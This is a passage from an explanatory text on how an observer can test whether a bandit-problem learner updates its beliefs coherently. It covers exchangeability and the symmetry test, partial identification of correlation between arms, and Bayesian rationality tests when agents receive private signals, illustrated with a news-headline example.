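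The new model is exchangeable because reordering the rounds only rearranges the terms of the sum. It also fits the agent's beliefs, because across-marginal exchangeability means that η already gives a history and its permutations the same probability, so averaging leaves that probability unchanged. In the two-coin example, with one odd and one even period, η gives two heads a probability of 1/2 in the first period and 1/4 in the second. The averaged model gives two heads a probability of 3/8 in both periods, and each coin still lands heads with probability 1/2.

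The argument requires that at least one joint model fits the beliefs, and sometimes none does. Suppose there are only two rounds and the agent initially gives each arm a 1/2 probability of success. It is certain that the second outcome will match the first, unless it pulls B twice, in which case it is certain they will differ. These beliefs pass every permutation check. For example, "A succeeds, then B succeeds" and "B succeeds, then A succeeds" both have a probability of 1/2, and "B succeeds, then B fails" has the same probability as the reverse.

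But no joint model fits them. B's outcome in the first round must match A's in the second, A's two outcomes must match each other, and A's outcome in the first round must match B's in the second. B's two outcomes must therefore match, but the agent is certain that they differ.

A third round would show that this agent fails the symmetry test. The agent gives "B succeeds, then B fails" a probability of 1/2. Any third outcome for B would repeat one of the first two, so the observer could reorder the history to begin with two identical outcomes for B. The agent gives every such history a probability of zero, so the probabilities of the reordered histories cannot all match those of the originals.

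### Two learners that fail

The halfway learner moves its estimate for an arm halfway towards each new outcome from that arm. It gives success-success-failure a probability of about 0.047 and failure-success-success about 0.078, so it fails the test. Only a comparison over at least three rounds can reveal this failure.

To see why, suppose the learner's current estimate for an arm is m. After a success the estimate becomes (1+m)/2, and after a failure it becomes m/2. Its probabilities for the two possible orders of one success and one failure are

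$$P(\text{success, failure})=m\cdot\frac{1-m}{2},\qquad P(\text{failure, success})=(1-m)\cdot\frac{m}{2}$$

These are equal for every m. Pulls of different arms don't affect each other, so swapping them makes no difference either. An observer who compares only the next two outcomes will never catch this learner, no matter how long the history before them.

Other learners are coherent about each arm separately but not about how the arms are related. For example, an agent might use results from arm a to predict arm b but ignore results from b when predicting a. Its probability of success on a is (s+½)/(n+1), where s is the number of successes in a's n past outcomes. For b, it uses the same formula but counts the outcomes of both arms. If the agent pulls only one of the arms, its predictions are exchangeable, so testing either arm alone would not reveal the incoherence.

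Mixing the arms reveals the problem in two rounds. A success on a raises the belief about b from 1/2 to 3/4, so "a succeeds, then b succeeds" has probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. A success on b leaves the belief about a at 1/2, so "b succeeds, then a succeeds" has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

A coherent agent may change one belief by more percentage points than the other, as long as both change by the same proportion. If its initial beliefs are 0.2 for a and 0.6 for b, and a success on a raises b to 0.75, then a success on b must raise a to 0.25. The first change is 15 percentage points and the second is 5, but each multiplies the belief by 1.25. The probability of success on both is 0.15 in either order, because 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.6 × 0.25.

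### Splitting the condition in two

Statisticians have studied which rules for predicting the next observation produce an exchangeable sequence. Fortini and Petrone present a theorem from earlier work that splits exchangeability into two conditions on predictions. The same split works for a bandit problem:

- **(i) Same beliefs.** After a history and any of its permutations, the agent has the same beliefs about the next outcome of every arm.
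- **(ii) Swap.** After any history, swapping the next two action-outcome pairs leaves their joint probability unchanged.

Together these are equivalent to across-marginal exchangeability. An observer can turn any history into any of its permutations by repeatedly swapping neighbouring pairs, so it is enough to look at one swap. The beliefs multiplied before the swapped pair stay the same. By (ii), the swapped pair contributes the same product as before. By (i), each later belief stays the same too, because it follows a permutation of the same history. The probability of the whole history therefore doesn't change. Conversely, if permuted histories always have equal probabilities, dividing the probability of a longer history by that of a shorter one gives both conditions. (This excludes histories to which the agent gives a probability of zero.)

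The halfway learner satisfies (ii) but violates (i), while the learner that generalises only from a to b does the opposite. Testing (i) requires different data from testing (ii).

#### What the next choice can show

An observer can check (i) from choices alone. If the agent holds the same beliefs after permuted histories, it should make the same next choice after each. Suppose the halfway learner has a last-round choice between arm A and a lottery with a 60% chance of the same prize. After success-success-failure on A, it gives A a 7/16 chance of success, so it takes the lottery. After failure-success-success, it gives A a 13/16 chance, so it chooses A. If the agent makes no random errors, these two choices prove that it violates (i).

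This check also works when many rounds remain, which makes it much easier to use than the switch-point method. Two histories that are permutations of each other remain so when the same outcomes are added to both, so (i) makes all the agent's later beliefs agree too. An agent that explores should therefore value exploration equally after both histories. Risk aversion doesn't matter either, because it affects both choices in the same way. The observer has to assume only that the agent treats past outcomes purely as evidence and breaks ties consistently. An agent that became more cautious after a recent loss, without changing its beliefs, could fail the check.

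Different choices after the two histories are stronger evidence against coherent updating than matching choices are for it. With a 30% lottery, the halfway learner chooses A after both histories and so passes the test. A program that follows a fixed rota also passes, because it ignores the clicks and so their order can't affect its choices.

#### What needs numbers

Some incoherent learners pass every comparison of this kind, even if the observer measures their beliefs exactly after each permuted history. One example is a learner that counts successes and ignores failures. After s successes, its probability that the next outcome is a success is (1+2s)/(2+2s). The order of past outcomes never affects its beliefs, so it satisfies (i). But its probability of success starts at 1/2, then becomes 3/4 after a success or stays at 1/2 after a failure, as with the earlier agent whose final beliefs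 matched. It therefore gives success-then-failure half the probability of failure-then-success, which violates (ii).

The learner behaves as if it were drawing from an urn that starts with one white ball, for success, and one black ball, for failure. It puts each ball back after drawing it, then adds two more white balls if the ball was white and nothing if it was black.

More generally, suppose it adds w white balls after a success and v black balls after a failure. It then assigns probability 1/(2(2+w)) to success-then-failure and 1/(2(2+v)) to failure-then-success, which are equal only if w = v. Any learner of this kind that gives good news more weight than bad news therefore violates (ii), even though its next prediction doesn't depend on the order of past outcomes.

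Chorbadzhiyska, Sariev and Savov (2025), in *Some developments of exchangeable measure-valued Pólya sequences*, summarise what is known about urns with any number of colours. If every draw adds balls, the urn can be exchangeable only if every draw adds the same total. Some exchangeable urns have draws that add nothing. With only two colours, though, if drawing one colour adds nothing, drawing the other must add balls in the urn's existing proportions, so the learner's predictions never change.

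Adding the same total each time is not enough when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose readers rate a headline with one, two or three stars. The urn begins with one ball for each rating. After each rating the learner adds one ball's worth of weight, but gives some of it to neighbouring ratings because it thinks they are similar:

| Rating seen | Added to one star | Added to two stars | Added to three stars |
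|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Two stars | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Three stars | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

This seems a sensible way to learn from few ratings, and it passes every check on the first two ratings. But after one star, the learner gives "two stars, then three" a probability of 0.3125 × 0.25 = 0.078 and "three stars, then two" a probability of 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. Exchangeable urns can share weight only within separate groups of outcomes, but the neighbourhoods here overlap. Fortini and Petrone cite a similar restriction on smoothed predictions as a sign that exchangeability can be hard to combine with other properties a statistician might want. An observer would also need very precise measurements to tell the two probabilities apart.

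To check (ii), an observer can multiply beliefs measured with switch points or have the agent bet on a whole history. Piermont and Teper (2016) turn the symmetry condition into an axiom about such bets. The observer fixes the first few arms in advance and lets the agent choose between two bets on them. One gives a prize at the end only if a particular history occurs, and the other ends with a lottery that gives the same prize with chance q. The agent is indifferent when q equals its probability for the history, as in the comparison for a single arm. The observer then repeats this with the arms and outcomes reordered. A coherent agent has the same switch point both times, but the halfway learner's can differ once the history has three rounds.

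With two arms and two outcomes per arm, (ii) requires six comparisons after each history. When outcomes are text or continuous quantities, there are too many comparisons to make. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, faced this problem with language models that predict labels from examples in the prompt. They approximate (i) by shuffling the examples several times and averaging the model's predictions. They call a full check of (ii) computationally infeasible, and instead require only that the model's prediction for a new case stay about the same, on average, if it first generates a hypothetical answer to another case.

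### What the weaker check misses

Jayasekera and colleagues use a requirement close to the martingale property, under which today's belief equals the average of tomorrow's possible beliefs. For a single arm with two outcomes, the martingale property is equivalent to (ii). The probability of a success in the next round is the probability of success-success plus that of success-failure. The probability of a success in the round after that is the probability of success-success plus that of failure-success. These are equal, as the martingale property requires, exactly when success-failure and failure-success have the same probability.

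With several arms, the martingale property is weaker than (ii). The agent that generalises only from a to b satisfies the martingale property in the first round, even though the swap comparison gives 3/8 and 1/4. Before any outcomes, it expects a pull of a to move its belief about b to either 3/4 or 1/4 with equal probability, which averages to its current belief of 1/2. It expects a pull of b to leave its belief about a at 1/2.

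The halfway learner satisfies the martingale property in every round. Fortini and Petrone explain that a predictor with this property is exchangeable if it is also stationary, meaning that the probability of a pattern does not depend on when it occurs. *Quasi-Bayes properties of a recursive procedure for mixtures* (2019) likewise states that a prediction rule is exchangeable if and only if it is stationary and gives all future observations the same distribution, conditional on the past. The halfway learner is not stationary, because it gives two successes a probability of 24/64 in rounds one and two but 26/64 in rounds two and three.

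A learner whose predictions have the martingale property must also believe that they will settle down in the long run. If the learner always moves its prediction halfway to the latest outcome, its predictions can settle only at 0 or 1. They therefore imply that every headline will eventually draw clicks from everyone or from no one, which would be an odd belief about a stable environment.

De Finetti also considered observations of several types, such as tosses of two coins that look almost alike, where each coin gives indirect information about the other. He called the observations partially exchangeable if reordering the tosses of either coin separately leaves the joint probability unchanged. This is the same symmetry as strong exchangeability, for which Piermont and Teper could find no earlier reference. Fortini and Petrone give a two-part prediction test for it, but their test assumes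 a new observation of every type in each round. A bandit problem provides only one observation per round, so the comparison has to use action-outcome pairs.

An agent might reasonably think that each outcome depends on the one before. The symmetry test would then be too strict, because reordering a history could destroy real evidence. A weaker condition, Markov exchangeability, requires equal probabilities only for sequences with the same starting point and the same number of each kind of transition. *Predictive Characterization of Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2014) finds that here too, a second condition similar to (ii) is needed in addition to the next prediction depending only on the right counts. In 2016, Piermont and Teper expected that extending their results on bandit problems to environments where outcomes depend on earlier ones would require different tools.

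### Other definitions of a Bayesian

Economists had already proposed several behavioural definitions of a Bayesian. The title of a 1993 paper by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton states its conclusion: "Dynamically consistent beliefs must be Bayesian." An agent is dynamically consistent if it still wants to carry out its plans when the time comes. Dynamic consistency is too weak to distinguish the halfway learner from an exchangeable one. Piermont and Teper define an agent's preferences after a history by comparing plans that differ only after that history, so every agent in their framework is dynamically consistent. The halfway learner can follow its plans and update by Bayes' rule from its unusual prior over sequences. The symmetry test also requires the prior to treat all the rounds alike.

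*Who is a Bayesian?*, which Teper wrote with Ehud Lehrer, is closer to the bandit problem. The agent in that paper forms a new belief about the next period each time, and its preferences in that period reveal the belief. Piermont and Teper suggest that an axiom from the paper could be adapted, at least when arms are independent, to identify agents whose beliefs have the martingale property, without requiring exchangeability. The halfway learner would count as Bayesian by this standard.

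In *A subjective model of experimentation* (Hyogo, 2007), an agent chooses an action that may provide information, together with a menu of options from which it will choose later. If it expects to learn something useful, it will value a larger menu more highly. Its rankings of these pairs of action and menu reveal which signals it expects and how informative it thinks they are. The model has only two periods, and the observer knows the set of possible states. In a bandit problem, the agent can already choose a different arm after each outcome, so Piermont and Teper don't need menus to identify its beliefs.

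Some economists have used indifference to order to characterise non-Bayesian rules, so this property alone does not make a rule Bayesian. In Zhao's *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, the agent receives information such as "rain is at least as likely as snow", which Bayes' rule cannot process unless the agent has beliefs about how such statements arise. Under Zhao's main axiom, the order of two such statements should not matter if they neither reinforce nor contradict each other. This axiom and two others characterise a family of rules that need no joint prior over the statements and the states of the world. Across-marginal exchangeability rules out more because it also compares how probable the agent thought each order was.

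## What choices cannot reveal about how the arms are related

When an agent passes the symmetry test, at least one exchangeable model of all the arms fits its marginal beliefs. Usually many models fit, and they differ in same-period correlation, the dependence between the outcomes that two arms would give in one period. Economists call this partial identification, which means that the data narrow an unknown to a set of values but not to a single value.

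In their 2016 paper, Piermont and Teper illustrate the problem with an investor who has nothing to learn. Each period the investor backs one of two projects. In one version, the economy is high or low with equal probability, and both projects do well when it is high and badly when it is low. In the other, each project does well half the time, independently of the other. Either way, both projects always have a 50% chance of a good result, whatever has happened before, so the investor's choices cannot show which version it believes.

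The same is true of any two agents with the same marginal beliefs, utility and discount factor. To value a strategy σ, an agent needs the probability of every history that σ might lead to, and it can work these out one round at a time. If σ picks arm a after history h, then

$$P_\sigma(h;a,x)=P_\sigma(h)\,\mu_{h,a}(x)$$

This formula depends on the agent's beliefs only through the marginal beliefs μ. Two agents with the same marginal beliefs therefore give every history the same probability under every strategy, and rank all strategies alike, even if their joint beliefs differ greatly.

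### Two headlines with one unknown click rate

The problem remains when the agent has something to learn. In Example 2 of their 2019 paper, Piermont and Teper consider two arms with the same unknown success rate, which is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4. For the news site, this could mean that a story is either dull or gripping and the headline doesn't affect the click rate.

Two programs could both believe this. The first also believes that each visitor would click on both headlines or on neither. The second believes that, given the rate, knowing how a visitor reacts to A doesn't help predict how the same visitor would react to B.

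Both programs initially give either headline a 1/2 chance of a click. A click on A raises the probability of the high rate from 1/2 to 3/4, so both programs now give the next visitor a probability of

$$\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac58$$

of clicking, whichever headline they show. If the first visitor doesn't click, the probability falls to 3/8. (The paper prints 5/16 and 3/16 for these beliefs, but those are the joint probabilities of both visitors' outcomes. For example, two clicks in a row have probability 1/2 × 5/8 = 5/16.) The programs continue to agree after longer histories. After s clicks and f failures to click, on any mixture of headlines, both put the odds of the high rate at 3^(s−f) to 1.

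The first program gains no advantage from being able to infer, after showing A, how the visitor would have reacted to B. It already assigned probability 1 to the two reactions matching, so the second reaction provides no further evidence about the click rate.

To see how much the choices leave open, let c be the probability that a single visitor would click on both headlines. If the click rate is 1/4, the share of visitors who would click on both could be anything from 0 to 1/4. If the rate is 3/4, it must be at least 1/2, because only a quarter of visitors would ignore A and a quarter would ignore B. It can be at most 3/4. Averaging over the two equally likely rates gives

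$$\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14\;\le\; c\;\le\;\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34=\tfrac12$$

The first program has c = 1/2. The second has c = 1/2 × 1/16 + 1/2 × 9/16 = 5/16. Every other value from 1/4 to 1/2 fits the same choices equally well. After a click on A, all these programs assign a 5/8 chance to the *next* visitor clicking on B, but the chance they assign to the *same* visitor clicking on B ranges from 1/2 to 1.

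The observer can still narrow the range of c. The initial beliefs alone allow any value from 0 to 1/2, since two events with probability 1/2 might never happen together. The way the program learns raises the lower limit to 1/4, which rules out the belief that visitors who like A are less likely than average to like B.

### When a short horizon reveals the correlation

Choices can sometimes identify same-period correlation exactly if the problem has only a few rounds. Examples 1.A and 1.B in Piermont and Teper's 2019 paper have two rounds and two projects, a and b. The agent is certain that each project will succeed exactly once, and thinks the success is equally likely to come in either round. In Example 1.A it believes that the projects succeed and fail together, and in Example 1.B it believes that they are independent. Project a pays 9 for a success and −9 for a failure, project b pays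 18 and −18, and the agent adds up its payoffs.

After the first outcome, the agent in 1.A is certain that either project will now do the opposite. The agent in 1.B is certain only about the project it has just tried, and still gives the other a 1/2 chance. They therefore value plans differently:

| First project | Second project after a success | Second project after a failure | Value if projects move together (1.A) | Value if projects are independent (1.B) |
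|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | b | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| b | a | b | 4.5 | 9 |
| a | b | a | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| b | b | a | −4.5 | −9 |

For instance, the agent in 1.A values the first plan at 4.5 because it expects −9 from a after a success and 18 from b after a failure. The agent in 1.B also expects −9 from a after a success, but it expects an average of 0 from b after a failure. One comparison between the first and third plans is enough to tell the agents apart.

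The observer can identify the correlation here because b succeeds exactly once. This makes "a and b both succeed in round one" the same event as "a succeeds in round one and b fails in round two". The second description is an ordinary history, and its probability under the marginal beliefs is 1/2 in Example 1.A and 1/4 in Example 1.B.

The observer's ability to infer the correlation exactly depends on these extreme beliefs. Piermont and Teper say in a footnote that they would have reached the same conclusions with milder ones, under which a project's chance of success is 4/9 after a success and 5/9 after a failure. With the milder beliefs, agents who think the projects move together would still behave differently from those who think they are independent, but the observer could no longer infer the exact correlation.

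For example, two agents might hold different beliefs about a dealer with a deck of ten cards, five marked "success" and five marked "failure". The first believes that the dealer draws one card each round, without replacing it, and that this card decides both projects. The second believes that the dealer draws a separate card for each project, also without replacing it. After seeing a success on either project in round one, both agents give each project a 4/9 chance of success in round two, and they rank all plans alike. But the first agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance that both projects succeed in round one, while the second puts that chance at 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9.

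Beliefs like these also become impossible as the horizon grows. With three rounds, a project can't succeed exactly once in every pair of rounds, because two of its three outcomes must match. The ten-card deck runs out after ten rounds. More generally, *On the extendibility of finitely exchangeable probability measures* (2015) gives a lower limit on the covariance between two outcomes in an exchangeable sequence of n rounds. In terms of correlation, the limit is −1/(n−1), which is −1 for two rounds and −1/9 for ten. With an infinite horizon, the correlation cannot be negative.

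*On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors* (Janson, Konstantopoulos and Yuan, 2014) shows that a mixture of coins can produce "exactly one success in two rounds" only if some of the weights are negative. For example, the weights can be 2 on a fair coin, −1/2 on a coin that always succeeds and −1/2 on one that always fails. These weights give the right probabilities, but no one can hold a prior with negative probabilities.

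Janson and colleagues also cite a result by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman on how quickly such cases disappear as the number of rounds grows. If an agent has exchangeable beliefs about N rounds, its beliefs about any two of them are close to a genuine mixture of independent processes. With two arms and two outcomes per arm, the agent's probabilities differ from the mixture's by at most 16/N, which is one percentage point for 1,600 rounds.

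### The model with independent arms

With an infinite horizon, de Finetti's theorem explains why same-period correlation has no effect on marginal beliefs. An exchangeable model of all the arms is a mixture of laws D, each of which gives the joint probabilities of all the arms' outcomes in one period. If θ is the prior over these laws and D_a is the part of D that concerns arm a alone, the probability of a history is

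$$P(a_1,x_1;\ldots;a_n,x_n)=\int \prod_{i=1}^{n} D_{a_i}(x_i)\,d\theta(D)$$

Each factor involves only one arm, so replacing every law D with one that has the same success rates but makes the arms independent would not change the probability of any history.

This replacement produces a strongly exchangeable model, whose probabilities stay the same when each arm's outcomes are reordered separately. The first news program's model does not have this property. It gives a probability of 3/16 to the event "the first visitor would click on both headlines and the second on neither". If we swap the two visitors' reactions to B but not to A, the event becomes "the first visitor would click only on A and the second only on B", to which the program gives a probability of 0. The second program gives both events a probability of 9/256.

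Piermont and Teper's Theorem 2 includes the earlier result that only one strongly exchangeable model fits the beliefs of an agent that passes the symmetry test. By their Theorem 3, an infinite-horizon model is strongly exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of laws under which outcomes are independent both across periods and between arms in the same period.

The main step in proving Theorem 3 is short. Suppose a single law D governs every round, and write D(sf), for example, for the probability that A succeeds and B fails. Swapping B's outcomes between two rounds must not change the probability, so

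$$D(ss)\,D(ff)=D(sf)\,D(fs)$$

For two arms with two outcomes each, this equation holds only if the arms are independent under D. To extend the argument to a mixture, Piermont and Teper imagine someone who sees every arm's outcome in every period. This person's forecasts eventually settle on one law. The forecasts for the next two periods have the same symmetry, so the arms must be independent under that law.

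González Casanova, Kurt and colleagues (2025), in *Partially exchangeable Markov chains and characterisation of multitype Lambda-coalescents*, give "internal" and "separate" exchangeability as other names for what de Finetti called partial exchangeability. Saarela, Stephens and Moodie (2020), in *The role of exchangeability in causal inference*, apply this symmetry to medical treatments. If patients within each treatment group are exchangeable, their outcomes behave like independent draws at an unknown success rate for that group, with one joint prior over all the groups' rates. The data are incomplete in the same way as in a bandit problem, because no one can see how a patient would have done on a different treatment.

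Under a strongly exchangeable model, an agent can still learn about one arm from another, because the prior can link their success rates. In Example 2, the headlines' rates are either both 1/4 or both 3/4, so a click on A raises the belief about B from 1/2 to 5/8. If the program instead treated the rates as independent, each equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4, a click on A would leave its belief about B at 1/2. Its choices would distinguish these priors, because the history (A, click; B, click) has probability 5/16 under the first and 1/4 under the second.

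There are therefore two ways in which arms can be related. Their success rates may go together, or their outcomes may coincide in a given period. For a single visitor, the covariance between the reactions to A and B is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(A,B)=\text{Cov}(p_A,p_B)+E\big[\text{Cov}(A,B\mid p_A,p_B)\big]$$

Here p_A and p_B are the headlines' click rates. The program's choices identify the first part, which is 1/16 in Example 2, but not the second, which could be anything from −1/16 to 3/16.

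For given rates, choices do not determine the probability of success on both arms within a range whose width is the smallest of p_A, p_B, 1−p_A and 1−p_B. This width is 1/4 for both of the possible rates in Example 2, which is why c can be anywhere from 1/4 to 1/2. Piermont and Teper say that with an infinite horizon the joint model is never completely identified, but there is a trivial exception when an agent is certain that each arm always gives the same outcome. The rates can then only be 0 or 1, so the range shrinks to a single value.

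### Correlation the agent can ignore

Piermont and Teper conclude that correlation between the arms within a period does not affect the optimal strategy in a bandit problem with an infinite horizon and exchangeable beliefs. An agent can treat the arms as independent within each period and find the same best strategies. The problem may still be hard to solve, since the agent has to use each arm's results to update its beliefs about the others' success rates.

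Knowing how the arms are correlated can still help if it gives information about their rates. For example, if a program knows that everyone who clicks on A would also click on B, it knows that B's click rate is at least as high as A's. *Best-Arm Identification in Correlated Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) sets out to find the best arm from fewer samples by using known correlations. This doesn't conflict with Piermont and Teper's result, because information that links the arms' rates changes the agent's marginal beliefs.

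Correlation would also matter if the program could show both headlines and earn a prize when the visitor clicked on at least one. In Example 2, the chance of at least one click is 1−c, which could be anywhere from 1/2 to 3/4. The two programs have the same marginal beliefs but would value this option at 1/2 and 11/16.

Agents may therefore disagree about joint outcomes forever, although Bayesians who see the same data normally come to agree in the long run. Suppose the true click rate in Example 2 is 3/4 and both programs see the same million visitors. Both become almost certain that three quarters of visitors would click on each headline. But the first still believes that three quarters would click on *both* headlines, while the second believes that only 9/16 would. More visitors won't resolve this disagreement, because each visitor sees only one headline.

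The symmetry test also cannot detect incoherent beliefs about same-period correlation. The person who believed that two fair coins match only in odd periods passed it. Someone who changed their mind every day for no reason about how the coins were related would also pass, as long as they always gave each coin a 1/2 chance of heads.

### What the agent itself cannot learn

An observer can't tell from an agent's choices how it believes the arms' payoffs are correlated within a period, and the agent can't learn the true correlation from its own data. Gui and Taşkesen (2025) prove this in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* for agents whose payoffs are subject to random shocks. In one of their examples, a retailer picks a price from a menu each period and sees only the profit at that price. It can learn how much profits vary at each price, but not whether conditions that are good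 for a high price are also good for a low one.

In Gui and Taşkesen's model, nature draws a set of shocks each period, one for each action, from a fixed joint distribution. The agent sees only the payoff from the action it took. Gui and Taşkesen prove that two joint distributions with the same marginal distributions produce data with exactly the same probabilities, however the agent explores, so even unlimited data cannot distinguish them. The marginal distributions are identified, because an agent that always takes the same action eventually learns the distribution of that action's shocks.

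This result is about the process that generates the data, while Piermont and Teper's is about the agent's beliefs. Together they imply that an agent's opinion about same-period correlation rests largely on assumptions that its data can't correct and its choices don't reveal. The data help only by revealing the arms' success rates, which narrows the range of possible correlations.

Beliefs about correlation stay hidden only if the agent ranks strategies by expected utility. The players that Gui and Taşkesen describe do not, so their choices carry information about same-period correlation. Each player picks the joint distribution of shocks that maximises the expected value of the best available payoff, then takes each action with the probability that it would be the best one under that distribution. A player that believed the shocks to two actions always matched would always take the action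 with the higher expected payoff, whereas one that believed they often differed would sometimes take the other.

Gui and Taşkesen suggest two kinds of richer feedback that would identify the dependence. The agent could see the outcomes of several actions under the same shock, for example by trying different prices on different groups of customers at the same time. Or the hidden conditions could last long enough for the agent to try several actions before they change.

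*Online Learning and Bandits with Queried Hints* (2022) studies a learner that can look at more than one arm per round. With four looks per round, the learner uses two to compare every pair of arms in turn. For each pair, it estimates the average amount by which one arm beats the other, counting rounds when it doesn't as zero. For two headlines, this is the probability that a visitor would click on A but not on B. Subtracting it from A's click rate gives c, the probability that a visitor would click on both. The learner's regret, meaning what it loses by not knowing the best choices in advance, grows roughly with the cube root of the number of rounds. No learner with one look per round can achieve this rate.

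An experimenter who simulates the arms knows what every arm would have produced, so they can offer the agent a bet on the results of two arms together. In Example 2, the agent would choose between a prize if the visitor would click on both headlines and a lottery with chance q of the same prize. The first program would switch to the lottery at q = 1/2 and the second at q = 5/16. The experimenter should save this bet for the last round, because an agent that saw the result earlier would learn something about both arms at once, which never happens in ordinary play of a bandit problem.

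## What remains testable when the agent may have private information

The symmetry test assumes that the history contains everything the agent has learned since the first round. An agent that also receives information the observer can't see may fail the test even though it is a Bayesian with an exchangeable prior.

The halfway learner gives the next click a probability of 7/16 after success-success-failure and 13/16 after failure-success-success. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would give it 3/5 after either order. Suppose that before each visitor arrives, an editor sends this Bayesian a private tip about whether that visitor will click. After either order, the Bayesian expects an encouraging tip with probability 13/30, which would raise its belief to 13/16, and a discouraging one with probability 17/30, which would lower it to 7/16. Weighted by these probabilities, the two possible beliefs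 average to 3/5, as Bayesian updating requires. If the discouraging tip happens to come after the first order and the encouraging one after the second, the Bayesian ends up with the same beliefs as the halfway learner.

An observer can invent tips like these for every history, so a log of choices and outcomes cannot prove that the halfway learner is incoherent. Restarting the program would show that each order always brings the same tip, but that would make the program's beliefs about where its tips come from inaccurate, not incoherent.

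In a more everyday example from *Subjective inference* (2025), someone expects a champion archer to hit the bullseye, then notices that the archer is drunk and becomes less confident. An analyst who models only the person's beliefs about where the arrow will land sees the probability of a bullseye fall, although nothing in the model would cause this under Bayes' rule. In a larger model that includes the archer's sobriety, the change is ordinary Bayesian updating.

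### Hidden signals can explain almost any change of belief

An observer can explain nearly everything in this way, according to *Tests of Bayesian Rationality* (Molavi, 2021). The paper assumes the observer has much better data than a log. The observer studies a large population of identical agents and knows their shared initial belief about some question and how often each later belief occurs, but doesn't know what signals the agents received in between or what signals they expected.

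By Molavi's theorem, if a question has finitely many possible answers, the only condition for beliefs to be consistent with Bayes' rule is that no agent ends up giving weight to an answer its prior ruled out. (With infinitely many answers, the ratio of the later probabilities to the earlier ones must also be bounded.) Even a Bayesian can end up giving weight to a ruled-out answer if it receives a signal it thought impossible, because Bayes' rule does not apply in that case.

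Molavi's example has two possible states, which for the news site could be that headline A is better or that headline B is. Many copies of the program start with a probability of 0.5 for A. Later, a quarter of them give A a probability of 0.8 and the rest are certain of it. Every copy has become more confident in A, which looks like wishful thinking.

If the copies had expected only the two signals that led to these beliefs, no Bayesian account would work, because 0.8 and 1 can't average to 0.5. But the copies may also have expected a third signal that never came:

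| Signal | Expected probability with A better | Expected probability with B better | Belief in A afterwards | How often it came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.8 | 1/4 |
| Proof | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Bad news | 0 | 0.4375 | 0 | Never |

Each later belief follows from Bayes' rule. For example, good news has a total probability of 0.3125, and the probability of good news together with A is 0.25, so the belief in A after good news is 0.25/0.3125 = 0.8. In Molavi's version of the true process, each headline is equally likely to be better, and the signals are unrelated to which one is. Half of the copies that are certain of A are therefore wrong. They are badly misinformed about their signals, but their beliefs are still coherent.

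The same recipe works in general. For any later belief ν, the observer invents an opposite belief ν⁻ that balances it:

$$\text{prior}=\varepsilon\,\nu+(1-\varepsilon)\,\nu^-$$

The weight ε is the largest that leaves no negative probabilities in ν⁻. It is 5/8 for the belief of 0.8 and 1/2 for the belief of 1, and the opposite belief is 0 both times. Weighting the two pairs equally gives the probabilities in the table. The observer can then suppose that the opposite signals never arrive, because a Bayesian can be wrong about how often signals occur.

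Better data about the agents' beliefs don't help much. The result holds even if the agents' prior about the question matches the true frequencies, and it extends to more than two periods. It also holds if the observer sees some of the agents' signals and knows how the world generates them, as long as the agents might have other signals. An example is a bandit problem in which the observer sees every outcome but can't rule out that the agent has private information. Tests based on the martingale property would reject Molavi's agents, but those tests assume that agents have correct beliefs about the data-generating process.

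### When the observer knows the possible signals

An experimenter who knows every signal the agent could receive can test much more. In *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, Shmaya and Yariv (2016) first show that any behaviour is consistent with standard updating unless the experiment limits what subjects may believe about its design. Without such limits, even apparent overconfidence and beliefs that hardly respond to evidence are consistent with it.

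Molavi summarises their result for an observer who knows the set of signals. The prior must lie in the convex hull of the posteriors, which means that some weighted average of the posteriors must equal the prior. With two states, the prior can't be lower than every posterior or higher than every posterior. The copies of the news program would fail this test if good news and proof were the only possible signals, because the prior of 0.5 is below both posteriors, 0.8 and 1.

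The weights in the average are the agent's own probabilities for the signals, which need not match the true frequencies. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) state the fact behind this condition: some signal produces a given distribution of posteriors if and only if the posteriors average to the prior. Suppose an agent's belief moves from 0.5 to 0.4 after a red light and to 0.9 after a green one. The agent meets the condition because it could have given red a probability of 80%, even if the light is nearly always green.

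In a bandit problem where the agent sees only outcomes, the observer can take the weights from the agent's marginal beliefs instead of guessing them. The learner that counts successes and ignores failures starts with a belief of 1/2, which rises to 3/4 after a success and stays at 1/2 after a failure. The starting belief is at the lower end of the range of the later ones, so the learner satisfies the convex-hull condition. But it expects each outcome with probability 1/2, so its later beliefs average 5/8 rather than 1/2, and an observer who measures all three beliefs can see that it is incoherent.

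### Known payoffs and unknown information

An observer who can't rule out private signals can still check whether the agent's choices make sense given its payoffs. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) studies an agent who sees a signal, acts, sees another signal and acts again. The observer knows the payoffs and a single sequence of actions. The observer can rationalise the sequence if, for some prior and information process, a Bayesian would take those actions with positive probability.

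In one of their examples, a CEO can stay out of a project, invest 1 and then pull back, or invest 1 twice. Two rounds of investment return 4 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones:

| Conditions | Stay out | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Bad | 0 | −1 | −2 |

An observer can rationalise investing and then pulling back, even though it loses 1 in either state, because the CEO may have received good news before the first round and bad news before the second.

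To show that *no* information could justify a sequence of actions, an observer needs a deviation rule, a way of changing the agent's actions that the agent could follow in real time. "Stay out if you would otherwise invest and then pull back" doesn't qualify, because the CEO may not yet know, when first investing, that they will pull back. The CEO could follow "Never invest", but this lowers their payoff by 2 in good conditions if they would otherwise have invested twice.

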